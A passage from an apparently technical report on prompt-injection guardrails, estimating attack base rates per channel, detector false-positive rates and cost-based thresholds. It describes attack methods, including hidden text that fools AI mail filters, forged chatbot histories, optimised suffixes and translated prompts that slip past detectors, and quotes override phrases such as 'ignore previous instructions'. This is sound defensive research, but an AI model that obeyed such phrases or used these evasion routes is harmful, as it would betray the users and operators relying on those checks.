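The Cloudflare and Microsoft figures are flag rates, so they include harmless emails that the filters flagged by mistake and leave out attacks that the filters missed. The malicious share in Cloudflare's data jumped in October 2025, but the company thinks the likely cause was an improvement in its classifier, so attackers' behaviour may not have changed. Operators can correct a flag rate if they know the detector's TPR and FPR for that channel, as discussed in the later section on unlabelled traffic.

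Rates also differ widely between senders. Among the top-level domains that Cloudflare ranked, more than 99% of the messages from addresses ending in .christmas or .lol were spam or malicious. For .cfd and .sbs, more than 90% were malicious, not counting spam. A company that rarely receives mail from such addresses will have a lower base rate than the global average, and a public enquiries mailbox may have a higher one.

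The rate can also change quickly. In business email compromise, an attacker typically poses as a colleague or executive to obtain money or information. Microsoft counted nearly 9 million cases in April 2026 and 3.4 million in May. If it screened 5 billion emails a day in both months, the rate fell from about 60 per million emails to 22 per million. Microsoft attributes the April peak to a small number of very large campaigns.

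#### Before and after the mail filter

An assistant usually reads email that has already been filtered, so it sees a different mix from the one that these companies report. If 5.6% of incoming emails are malicious, and the filter removes 99% of those without removing any legitimate mail, only 0.06% of the emails that reach the mailbox are malicious. A guardrail threshold chosen for the incoming mail would be based on a rate of attacks nearly a hundred times too high. The remaining attacks are also the ones that were hardest for the filter to recognise.

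#### Instructions aimed at an AI

None of the email figures so far measures prompt injection. Security companies write about injections in email, but they disagree about what the term covers. Bertiger and Wescott, who work at the email security company Sublime, describe a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that contained an Adidas newsletter hidden at font size zero, and a scam healthcare announcement that contained hidden text from a romance novel. They call both indirect prompt injection because the hidden text was meant to persuade an AI filter that the message was harmless.

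Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* would classify most such tricks as scanner evasion, because it counts a message as prompt injection only if the hidden text is an instruction that an AI might carry out. Neither the newsletter nor the novel tells an assistant to do anything. Mimecast also sells email security, but its definition is closer to the one used for web pages above. It notes that hidden text is common in legitimate email, for example in footers and accessibility markup, so counting hidden text would considerably exaggerate the number of attacks.

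Bertiger and Wescott say that they seldom see injections in the form that makes headlines, such as "ignore previous instructions", and put these at "less than 1%". They don't state what the percentage is a share of, and the answer matters a great deal:

- As a share of all emails, it allows up to 10,000 injections per million.
- As a share of malicious emails, it allows up to 560 per million, if 5.6% of emails are malicious as in Cloudflare's data.
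- As a share of the messages that the two researchers call prompt injections, it would probably be much lower again, but there is no total from which to calculate it.

The running example assumes 1,000 injections per million emails, which fits only the most generous of these readings. At 560 per million, the example detector's precision in email would fall from 8% to about 5%. Vendors see their own customers' mail and have products to sell, so even a clearer figure from one of them would need confirmation.

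Mimecast also cites Google's 32% rise when it describes a growing danger from injections "in emails or web content". Google's scan covered only web pages, so the figure can't show whether email injections are also rising.

Microsoft's new mail filter feature could eventually supply a better count. Microsoft says it looks for attacks designed to steal information, discover which tools an assistant has, or expose its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This fairly narrow definition would leave out pranks and advertising. Even if these messages were counted separately from other phishing, the count would give only a flag rate and would miss any attacks the detector fails to recognise.

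### User chat

Jacob and colleagues argue that people rarely attack themselves. This applies to a user's own assistant but not to a shop's public chatbot, whose visitors may enjoy making it write code or offer absurd discounts.

Counts of harmful or toxic messages don't measure how often injections occur, because a toxic message may not contain an injection, and a polite request to print the system prompt isn't toxic. Using a moderation system's flag rate as the base rate of injections would therefore count the wrong kind of message, in addition to including the detector's errors.

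The base rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. Suppose 1,000 people send a service 10,000 messages, and 100 of those messages come from one person trying to override the service's instructions. The attacks make up 1% of messages but come from 0.1% of users. A rate based on suspended accounts would be closer to 0.1%, but a guardrail that scores each message needs the 1% figure.

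*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 add-ons that website owners use to put an AI chatbot on their sites. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 websites, accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it is genuine. A visitor can forge earlier messages, including some that appear to come from the developer. In the paper's experiments, such forgeries made attackers three to eight times more successful at getting the chatbot to do things it wasn't meant to do.

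These forged histories make attacks harder to count. The browser may send the same false message with every new request, so one attack can appear ten times in the logs of a ten-turn conversation. If the guardrail scores only the newest message, the attack may not appear at all. An operator has to decide whether to count new messages, full requests or conversations before measuring how many are malicious.

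Kaya and colleagues measured how many sites had this weakness but not how often visitors exploited it, so the 1% chat rate in the running example is still an assumption.

### Tool outputs

The same study has the most useful number on tool outputs, though it also concerns exposure. Fifteen of the 17 add-ons can copy text from the website for the chatbot to use in its answers, and they don't separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' text, such as reviews. Kaya and colleagues audited randomly selected e-commerce sites that used these chatbots and found that about 13% had already exposed the chatbot to text from third parties.

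The 13% figure counts chatbots that could read text written by strangers, so using it as a base rate of malicious inputs would be a mistake. Most strangers who write reviews only want to discuss the product. To estimate a base rate, an operator also needs to know how often the chatbot retrieves outsiders' text and how much of that text is malicious.

Suppose reviews make up a fifth of the passages that a chatbot on an exposed site retrieves, and one retrieved review in 10,000 contains an injection. The base rate on that site is then 20 injections per million passages. If 13% of sites are exposed and all sites retrieve text equally often, the average across all sites is 2.6 per million. Only the 13% is measured, but the example shows that the attack rate can be far lower than the exposure rate. The average across all sites is also of little use to the owner of an exposed one.

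Exposure is growing. Kaya and colleagues found the chatbots on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. In a spot check of 200 sites from the 2024 list, only 125 had a chatbot that responded.

A tool output that combines several sources is more likely to contain an injection than any one of those sources. If a search tool returns the text of ten randomly chosen web pages as a single output, about 80 outputs per million will contain an injection, compared with 8 per million individual pages. Using the per-page rate for these outputs would underestimate their base rate by a factor of ten.

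An assistant may also read workplace messages through a tool. Microsoft reported that phishing attacks through its Teams chat service rose by 19% from March to April 2026 and by another 10% from May to June. Like the email counts, these figures cover attempts to deceive people, and they can't be turned into a rate without the total number of Teams messages.

Tool servers, which offer tools to many agents, and agent add-ons also need separate counts, because one malicious server can contaminate every output it returns. If one server in 1,000 is malicious but handles 5% of an agent's calls, the agent's base rate may be as high as 5% of outputs. An operator therefore can't use the share of malicious entries in a tool catalogue as the share of malicious outputs, and would have to weight each tool by how often its agents use it.

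Simulated environments such as AgentDojo can't provide a base rate for malicious tool outputs, because their designers decide how many outputs contain attacks. They are useful for measuring a detector's true and false positive rates.

### The rates side by side

| Channel and what is counted | Unit | Rate | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: explicit injections of any kind | Page | About 8 per million | Phrase search and manual review, Khodayari and colleagues | Too low, because the search misses unfamiliar wordings, other languages and images |
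| Web: explicit injections of any kind | Host | About 1.1 per 100,000 | Same | Too low, for the same reasons |
| Web: data theft and system commands | Page | At most 0.13 per million | Same search, with all three sources counted against the crawl's total | Too high for the phrases searched, but blind to attacks that avoid them |
| Email: spam | Message | 45% | Kaspersky's telemetry, reported by IT-Online | Far too high as a rate of attacks |
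| Email: malicious messages | Message | 5.6% | Flags from Cloudflare's classifier | Unclear for incoming mail; too high for a filtered mailbox |
| Email: phishing | Message | Roughly 1.7% | Microsoft's detections divided by an earlier daily volume | Unclear, because the two counts may differ in scope |
| Email: instructions aimed at an AI | Not stated | "Less than 1%" | Remark by Bertiger and Wescott | Unknown without a denominator |
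| User chat: attempts to override instructions | Message | 1% | Assumption in the running example | Too high for most private assistants; uncertain for public chatbots |
| Tool outputs: exposure to outsiders' text | E-commerce site with a chatbot add-on | About 13% | Manual audit by Kaya and colleagues | Far too high if read as a rate of attacks |

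## How ordinary inputs differ between channels and shift the false-positive rate

The calculations in the running example have so far used an FPR of 1% for every channel. A real detector's FPR varies widely between channels because their harmless text differs. One widely used detector flags about 1% of business emails but two-thirds of the harmless records that a simulated customer-service system returns.

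### A changed base rate and changed text

Each class of input, such as benign or malicious email, has its own class-conditional distribution, which describes the kinds of inputs that arrive and how often each kind occurs. The base rate determines the share of inputs that come from each class, but not what those inputs look like. The false-positive rate depends only on the benign distribution, the detector and its threshold.

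Precision can therefore fall either because the base rate drops or because the FPR rises. In the running example's email channel, the base rate is 0.1%, the FPR is 1% and precision is 8.3%. If the base rate drops to 0.02% and the benign emails stay the same, the FPR is still 1%, but precision falls to 1.8%. Now suppose the base rate stays at 0.1%, but the company connects its ticketing system to the mailbox and the detector flags many of the automated notices. If this raises the FPR to 5%, precision also falls to 1.8%. The results match because dividing the base rate by five changes the odds by almost exactly as much as multiplying the FPR by five.

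The two cases differ in other ways. The first mailbox produces about 10,000 alarms per million emails and the second about 51,000. The first is also a case of label shift, so the detector's ROC curve is unchanged and the operator can calculate precision at any threshold from old test results. In the second case, the old curve no longer describes the channel. The operator has to score a fresh sample of benign emails to find out what the threshold now does. (Changed text also misleads methods that estimate a base rate from unlabelled traffic, because many of them assume label shift.)

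New kinds of attack can change the true-positive rate in the same way, but this change is harder to measure because most channels supply plenty of benign inputs and very few attacks.

### What sets benign text apart in each channel

Jacob and colleagues distinguish conversational data, which people type to a chatbot, from application-structured data, in which an application combines its own prompt, such as an instruction to summarise a passage, with text from a user or a third party. An application-structured input contains an instruction even when nobody has tampered with it. A developer screening requests from one application sees only application-structured inputs, but a model provider screening everything sent to the model sees both kinds and so needs a low false-positive rate on both.

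Business email is full of requests such as "Please send me the signed copy by Friday", which have the same imperative grammar as an injection. When Liu used general-purpose LLMs as detectors, the prompt had to include an instruction not to flag ordinary requests between people. Replies also quote earlier messages, so a harmless sentence that triggers one false alarm may trigger another with every reply. Newsletters often contain hidden preview text, which mail programs display beside the subject line. Liu gives a single FPR for all emails, so the separate effects of quoted threads and hidden text are unknown.

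Web pages contain a lot of text that visitors never see. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a benchmark from 100,000 anonymised tool outputs of a commercial browser agent and modelled its pages on the nested HTML in those outputs. They gave every page, malicious or not, harmless "distractors" that resemble attacks, such as code comments, hidden text and hidden form fields. A detector that treated hidden text as a sign of attack would flag many of the benign pages.

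Tool outputs are often serialized records, meaning data written out as named fields and values in a format such as JSON or YAML. In one AgentDojo task, the agent changes a password and the tool returns a single field with the text "Password updated." The record contains no instruction, yet PIGuard gives it a score of 1.00.

### Fifteen detectors on harmless text and tool outputs

Measuring an FPR requires inputs known to be benign. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and without any attacks in the environment, so the tool outputs were certain to be benign. This yielded 339 outputs from 97 tasks, and the same method yielded 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. For comparison, Liu sampled 7,504 passages of 80 to 220 words, about a third each from business emails,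 educational web pages and READMEs, the files that introduce software projects.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web passages, 1.2% of the emails and 9.8% of the READMEs. It flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. An operator who had tested it only on email and web text would not have seen the higher rates on the other inputs.

| Detector | Ordinary passages flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged |
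|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A detector can produce more false positives on prose than on tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of the ordinary passages but hardly any tool outputs, so a buyer who tested it only on prose might have rejected a detector that rarely interrupts an agent.

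One flag stops a task, and AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. If false alarms were independent, PIGuard's false-alarm rate would stop about 70% of tasks, but the measured figure is 59.8%. The difference would be explained if false alarms cluster in certain tasks, or if the number of outputs varies between tasks.

#### What carries over from one agent benchmark to the other

Detectors with a high FPR on AgentDojo usually had a high FPR on τ-bench too. Liu measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.67, so about five in six pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks. This consistency is useful for ruling out detectors, especially since the two benchmarks have different authors, tools and output formats.

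The FPRs themselves were much less consistent between the two benchmarks. ProtectAI v2's FPR more than doubled from AgentDojo to τ-bench, while PIGuard's fell by almost two-thirds and Prompt Guard 1's by 85%. An operator can expect a detector that often raises false alarms on one agent's outputs to do so on another's, but can't use the first agent's FPR to calculate precision for the second.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain estimates. If a detector flags none of 339 independent outputs, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.9% at the 95% confidence level. With 1,533 outputs, the limit is 0.2%. Even zero false positives on these benchmarks therefore can't show that a detector meets the 0.09% FPR needed for 50% precision in the running example's email channel.

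The rankings for detection were much less stable. At an FPR of 1% on each benchmark, the rank correlation for the TPR was 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only fifteen detectors. Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%. Therefore, only a detector's performance on benign inputs was at all predictable from one agent to the other.

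#### Why a stricter threshold may not help

Raising the threshold in a channel with a high FPR helps only if attacks score higher than the benign inputs that cause the false alarms. On a set of harmless and attacked AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's default threshold caught 73.1% of injections at an FPR of 20.0%, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 3.7. At a threshold that lowered the FPR to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections, and the ratio fell to 2.1. A flag became weaker evidence of an attack at the stricter threshold because many of the highest scores belonged to harmless outputs.

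ProtectAI v2 did even worse, catching 0.5% of injections at an FPR of 1%, so a harmless output was more likely to trigger an alarm than an attacked one.

#### Training data and format

PIGuard performed very differently on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. At its default threshold, it caught 92.6% of injections and flagged only 0.2% of benign inputs. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including exact copies of 31% of the benchmark's clean emails. The low FPR on BIPIA was therefore measured partly on text that PIGuard had been trained on with the correct labels.

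Training on an attack was less useful when the text around it was new. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench outputs, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, although its training data contained none of their attacks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This explanation fits the results, but enough data to check it had been published for only these two detectors.

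Format alone can change the FPR considerably. The READMEs that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and when Liu removed the markup, the FPR on READMEs fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about three-quarters of the injections.

Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs when Liu labeled them "other" and 4.4% when Liu labeled the same outputs as tool results. A developer who left the label at a generic value would have blocked most of the agent's work.

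But a lower FPR at the default threshold doesn't always mean a better detector. At an FPR of 1%, Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections with the correct label, compared with 30.3% with the generic label. On τ-bench, the correct label raised the TPR slightly, from 92.3% to 95.2%. Much of the label's effect was to lower scores in general, which an operator could also have achieved by raising the threshold.

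Both agent benchmarks are simulations with fairly tidy records, and the ordinary passages were short, while real tool outputs include long documents and raw HTML. If markup has the same effect on web pages as it had on READMEs, ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate is probably higher than 0.5% for an agent that reads unprocessed pages.

### Real chat traffic and curated prompts

The text in a single channel can also differ from the text a developer used to set the threshold. Jacob and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds on application-structured inputs and applying them to chat. They used two versions of their detector, only one of which had chat messages in its training data.

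| FPR on application-structured inputs | FPR on chat, trained with chat | FPR on chat, trained without chat |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

The version trained without chat had a false-positive rate about twice the target at the loosest threshold and more than six times the target at the strictest. Adding chat to the training data reduced this error at every threshold, but it also lowered the true-positive rate on application inputs from 70.9% to 53.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A developer who screens only one application would be better off with the version trained without chat.

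These chat messages were probably easier to classify than real ones. Jacob and colleagues removed from their chat test data every message that a moderation tool rated more than 1% likely to be toxic. This prevented jailbreaks from counting as injections, but it also removed harmless messages that looked slightly suspicious.

#### Thresholds that fail on real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift using prompts from real users. The paper studied jailbreak detectors that read an LLM's internal signals, so its results are evidence about how thresholds behave, not about how well detectors catch prompt injection. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.

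Researchers first set each threshold so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, scored above it. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. They then applied the thresholds to benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. There, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four LLMs it monitored.

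The problem wasn't specific to MTK or to ToxicChat. Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four LLMs, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the threshold exceeded its 5% target on WildChat, a second collection of real messages. They also checked several possible explanations:

- A threshold based on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but they calculated that chance should rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Most combinations exceeded that.
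- WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process, so some "false alarms" might have been real jailbreaks. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.
- Some of MTK's benign reference prompts came from Dolly, which may have given other Dolly prompts unusually low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because a simple detector with no reference prompts, based on how unpredictable the wording is, had an FPR of 12.2% to 17.4% on ToxicChat.

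Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. An operator without data from its own traffic is therefore better off setting thresholds on real chat from another service than on a curated set.

#### What the corrected threshold misses

When Tehabsim and colleagues recalculated MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its detection rate fell too. On Llama-2, the average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier rate was high partly because the threshold was so low that MTK also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless messages.

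The average also includes some almost complete failures. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of attacks in the SAA family, which add a string of characters chosen by optimisation to a harmful request. On Llama-2, it caught 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu.

AUROC, the usual summary measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. For SAA attacks on Llama-3 it was 0.918, but a detector can reach that value and still miss every attack at a false-positive rate of 5%. This happens if the attacks all score higher than about 90% of benign prompts but lower than the top 5%. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of SAA attacks detected from 11.4% to 100%. If an operator adjusts the threshold to compensate for a modest change in a channel's benign text, the adjustment could therefore determine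 whether a whole family of attacks gets through.

Adding examples of the missed attacks helped in some cases. When Tehabsim and colleagues added prompts resembling SAA to MTK's reference set and reset the threshold, its TPR for SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the rest. An operator who makes such a fix has to retest every family, because detection of the others can fall even when detection of the intended one improves.

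### Harmless text about attacks

Some harmless inputs resemble attacks, for example when a developer asks how to write a system prompt or a student asks what a prompt injection is. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench, whose precision figures appeared earlier, to measure how detectors treat these "hard-benign" inputs. It has an ordinary test set and separate sets for hard-benign prompts, disguised attacks, specialist subjects and changed formats, so that a weakness in one of them is visible even when the average is good.

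The hard-benign set contains 1,472 prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from three public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting prompts that mentioned subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour, without using any detector's output. They wrote the other 600 to be as difficult as possible. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 and agreed on whether each prompt was benign in all but one case, so labelling errors can explain very little of what follows.

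The best detector in Shire and Kim's study, DeBERTa-v3-FT, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts there. It flagged 31.4% of the 872 prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote. The off-the-shelf ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% and 41.0% of those two sets, compared with 1.2% of the emails in Liu's test.

#### Why no threshold repairs it

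Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 to find one that flagged at most 10% of the 872 prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. On their test set, an F1 of 0.95 requires a detector to catch at least about 90% of attacks. They trained DeBERTa-v3-FT five times with different random starting points, and no version had a threshold that met both conditions. The lowest false-positive rate with an F1 of at least 0.95 was 22.6% on average.

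In one of the five versions, 62.8% of hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, with very few in between, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes hardly any false alarms. Removing the rest requires a threshold so high that attacks also start to pass.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. Shire and Kim roughly halved the detector's calibration error with a standard correction, but exactly the same hard-benign prompts scored above 0.5. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores has this limitation, because a harmless prompt that outscored an attack before the correction will still outscore it.

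An operator who could accept a lower TPR would have more thresholds to choose from. The F1 condition comes from a test set in which more than half the inputs are attacks, and it rules out a threshold that catches, say, 70% of attacks with few false alarms. "No threshold" therefore means no threshold that also catches nearly all the attacks.

#### What the detector responds to

Shire and Kim could directly inspect the reasons for a score only in a simpler detector based on word counts. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions" raised its attack score, and terms typical of attempts to override instructions appeared in 22.7% of the 872 harmless prompts. The detector gave a score of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. DeBERTa-v3-FT makes similar mistakes, but it has not been shown to rely on the same words.

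Phrasing also affected how often DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged prompts. It flagged 59.1% of those that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 24.7% of the others. The source had a separate effect, and the model flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. Dolly was also the set on which Tehabsim and colleagues' thresholds looked accurate, so a developer who tests on it alone risks overestimating both the model and the thresholds.

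Extra training greatly reduced false positives only on prompts that resembled the new training examples. After Shire and Kim added 419 hand-written hard-benign examples to the training data, DeBERTa-v3-FT's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A team that wrote both its extra training examples and its test prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Training on examples from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test this.

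In tests on harmless texts from specialist fields, the word-count detector flagged 25.2% of passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, but 1.2% of financial texts and none of the medical ones. A law firm's documents could therefore produce many times more false alarms than a clinic's, even if both arrive through the same kind of channel and contain equally few attacks.

#### From a stress test to a channel's rate

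The 31.4% isn't an estimate of the FPR in any real channel, because most channels contain far fewer prompts about security. If a share h of a channel's benign inputs is hard-benign, the overall rate is a weighted average:

channel FPR = (1 − h) × ordinary FPR + h × hard-benign FPR

DeBERTa-v3-FT has an FPR of 1.2% on ordinary benign inputs and 31.4% on hard-benign ones. At those rates, a channel in which 1% of benign inputs are hard-benign would have an overall FPR of about 1.5%. At 5% the FPR would be about 2.7%, and at 20%, which is plausible for a security team's help desk, about 7%. In the first of these channels, about a fifth of the false alarms would come from the 1% of benign users who ask about security.

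### Measuring the rate in each channel

An operator who knows the exact base rate still needs the FPR on each channel to estimate precision. Suppose 0.1% of inputs are malicious in both email and tool outputs, and ProtectAI v2 catches every attack. At its FPR of 1.2% on business emails, its precision would be about 8%. At its FPR of 66.9% on τ-bench outputs, its precision would be 0.15%, or one correct alarm in about 670. This difference comes entirely from the benign text.

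The FPR is usually the easier of the two to measure because it doesn't require any attacks. For an agent, Liu recommends replaying its own tool calls in an environment with no attacks and counting both flagged outputs and stopped tasks. The detector has to receive the text exactly as it would in deployment, with the same markup, field names and source labels.

In email or chat, an operator can estimate a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) by scoring a sample of ordinary traffic, without labeling it. The share flagged exceeds the FPR by π × (TPR − FPR), where π is the base rate and TPR is the true-positive rate, so the excess is never more than the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, a flag rate of 5% means the FPR is at least 4.9%. At that base rate, the estimate is useless for a detector with an FPR near 0.1%, because real attacks could account for most of the flags.

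A low FPR also takes a large sample to confirm. For half the alarms in the email channel to be correct, the FPR must be no higher than 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below that level, the operator would have to test the detector on about 3,300 independent benign emails and get no false alarms. Where the traffic is mixed, the operator may need that many for each major kind of message, because a low FPR on short questions doesn't show that the FPR is low on automated notices or legal documents.

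An operator can set a separate threshold for each channel only if the detector returns a score. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the LLM-based systems they tested return no score that could be used this way. The operator can still measure the FPR of such a system in each channel, but can change it only by altering the text, the instructions to the detector or the detector itself.

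## Setting a threshold from the base rate and the cost of each error

In the running example's email channel, 92% of alarms are false. To decide whether to raise the threshold, an operator also needs to know how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm, because one leaked contract may be worse than dozens of delayed newsletters.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a missed attack costs C_FN, and an input with a certain score has a probability p of being malicious. Flagging the input does harm only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)·C_FP. Passing it does harm only if it is malicious, so the expected cost of passing is p·C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

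p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) derived this rule for any decision between two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule sometimes favours acting on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for p is 1/101, or about 1%, so the guardrail should flag an email that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

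The base rate is hidden inside p. By the odds formula, the odds that an input is malicious are its likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π), and flagging is cheaper when those odds exceed C_FP/C_FN. Rearranging gives a cutoff for the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio > C_FP/C_FN × (1 − π)/π

The two rules always give the same decision. The first suits a score calibrated for the channel, and its cutoff is the same in every channel with the same error costs. The second suits a measure of evidence that doesn't include the base rate, so its cutoff must rise as attacks become rarer.

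#### What counts as a cost

The two costs affect the threshold only through their ratio. Below, "cost ratio" means C_FN/C_FP, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed attack.

Correct decisions can have costs too, such as the time spent logging a blocked attack. In that case, C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a harmless input instead of passing it, and C_FN is the extra cost of passing a malicious input instead of flagging it. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he found in the costs published with a set of German loan applications. An operator would make a similar mistake by recording a loss of 100 when an email leaking a contract gets through and a gain of 100 when the guardrail stops it. This counts the leak twice and doubles the cost ratio.

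The base rates count attempted attacks, so C_FN, the cost of a missed attack, has to be an average over all attempts, including those the assistant would have ignored. If a successful attack costs as much as 100,000 false alarms and the model follows 3.9% of injections, as in Khodayari and colleagues' test on plain text, the cost ratio is 0.039 × 100,000 = 3,900.

This figure can vary considerably with the model the guardrail protects. BrowseSafe++ (Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, tested language models as detectors and, separately, as assistants working on a task. On 19.74% of pages, Sonnet 5 followed an injection as an assistant that it had flagged as a detector. GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%. Acting on those flags would therefore prevent about ten times as many successful attacks per page with Sonnet 5 as with GPT-5.5.

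### The running example at two cost ratios

With a cost ratio of 100, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is about 1 in chat, 10 in email and 1,240 on web pages. The example detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 in all three, which is enough in chat and email but far too low on the web. The table shows the same result, with costs measured in units of one false alarm.

| Channel | Cutoff | Losses avoided per million inputs | Cost of false alarms | Net saving |
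|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User chat | 1 | 900,000 | 9,900 | 890,100 |
| Email | 10 | 90,000 | 9,990 | 80,010 |
| Web pages | 1,240 | about 730 | 10,000 | about −9,270 |

Email flags are worth acting on even though 92% of them are wrong. On the web, the detector catches about seven attacks and raises 10,000 false alarms per million pages, so flagging does more harm than it prevents. That would still be true with Jacob and colleagues' detector, whose flags have a likelihood ratio of 653 at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

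Operators can also calculate the lowest base rate at which flagging is worthwhile. For this detector and a cost ratio of 100, it is about 111 malicious inputs per million. The email channel would still be above that level if its base rate were a ninth of the assumed figure. The web rate of 8 per million is a lower bound, but the true rate would reach 111 only if the phrase search missed about 13 of every 14 injections.

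If a missed attack does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, perhaps because the agent can make payments, the web cutoff falls to about 12. Catching the seven attacks then prevents as much harm as about 73,000 false alarms would cause, while flagging raises 10,000 false alarms, so flagging is worthwhile.

This still assumes an FPR of 1%, which is low for web pages. The frontier models in Zhang and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ flagged between about 4% and 28% of benign pages. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 3.77% in its best setting. Even if a detector with that FPR caught every injection, its flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 27, and flagging would be worthwhile only at a cost ratio above about 4,700. At an FPR of 27.64%, the cost ratio would have to exceed 34,000.

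#### When the rule flags everything or nothing

At a cost ratio of 10,000, the rule blocks even the inputs that the detector passes in the other two channels. For email, the cutoff falls to 0.0999, which is below the likelihood ratio of 0.101 for an email that the detector passes (the 10% of attacks it passes divided by the 99% of benign emails it passes). In each channel, the detector's decision affects whether an input is blocked only within a certain range of cost ratios.

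| Channel | Flag nothing if the cost ratio is below | Flag everything if it is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| User chat | 1.1 | 980 |
| Email | 11 | 9,900 |
| Web pages | 1,380 | 1.2 million |

The lower limit is the number of false alarms per true alarm. Below it, flags at this threshold shouldn't trigger a block. The operator can look for a higher threshold at which flags are stronger evidence, get a better detector, or use the flags only for monitoring.

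If the rule flags everything, then under the stated costs the assistant shouldn't read the channel at all. That may be right for an agent that can move money and has no real need to read strangers' email. More often it suggests that the operator has overestimated the loss, perhaps by ignoring a later barrier such as the user's approval, or has undervalued the work that blocking would prevent. Elkan notes that flagging everything is also optimal if flagging a harmless input costs no more than passing it, so an operator who sets C_FP to zero will get this result with any detector.

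The rule also assumes that total harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. Wrongly blocking 10,000 messages may do more than 10,000 times the harm of wrongly blocking one if users abandon the assistant, or if reviewers stop reading alarms, as Axelsson expected them to.

### Correct the score or move the threshold

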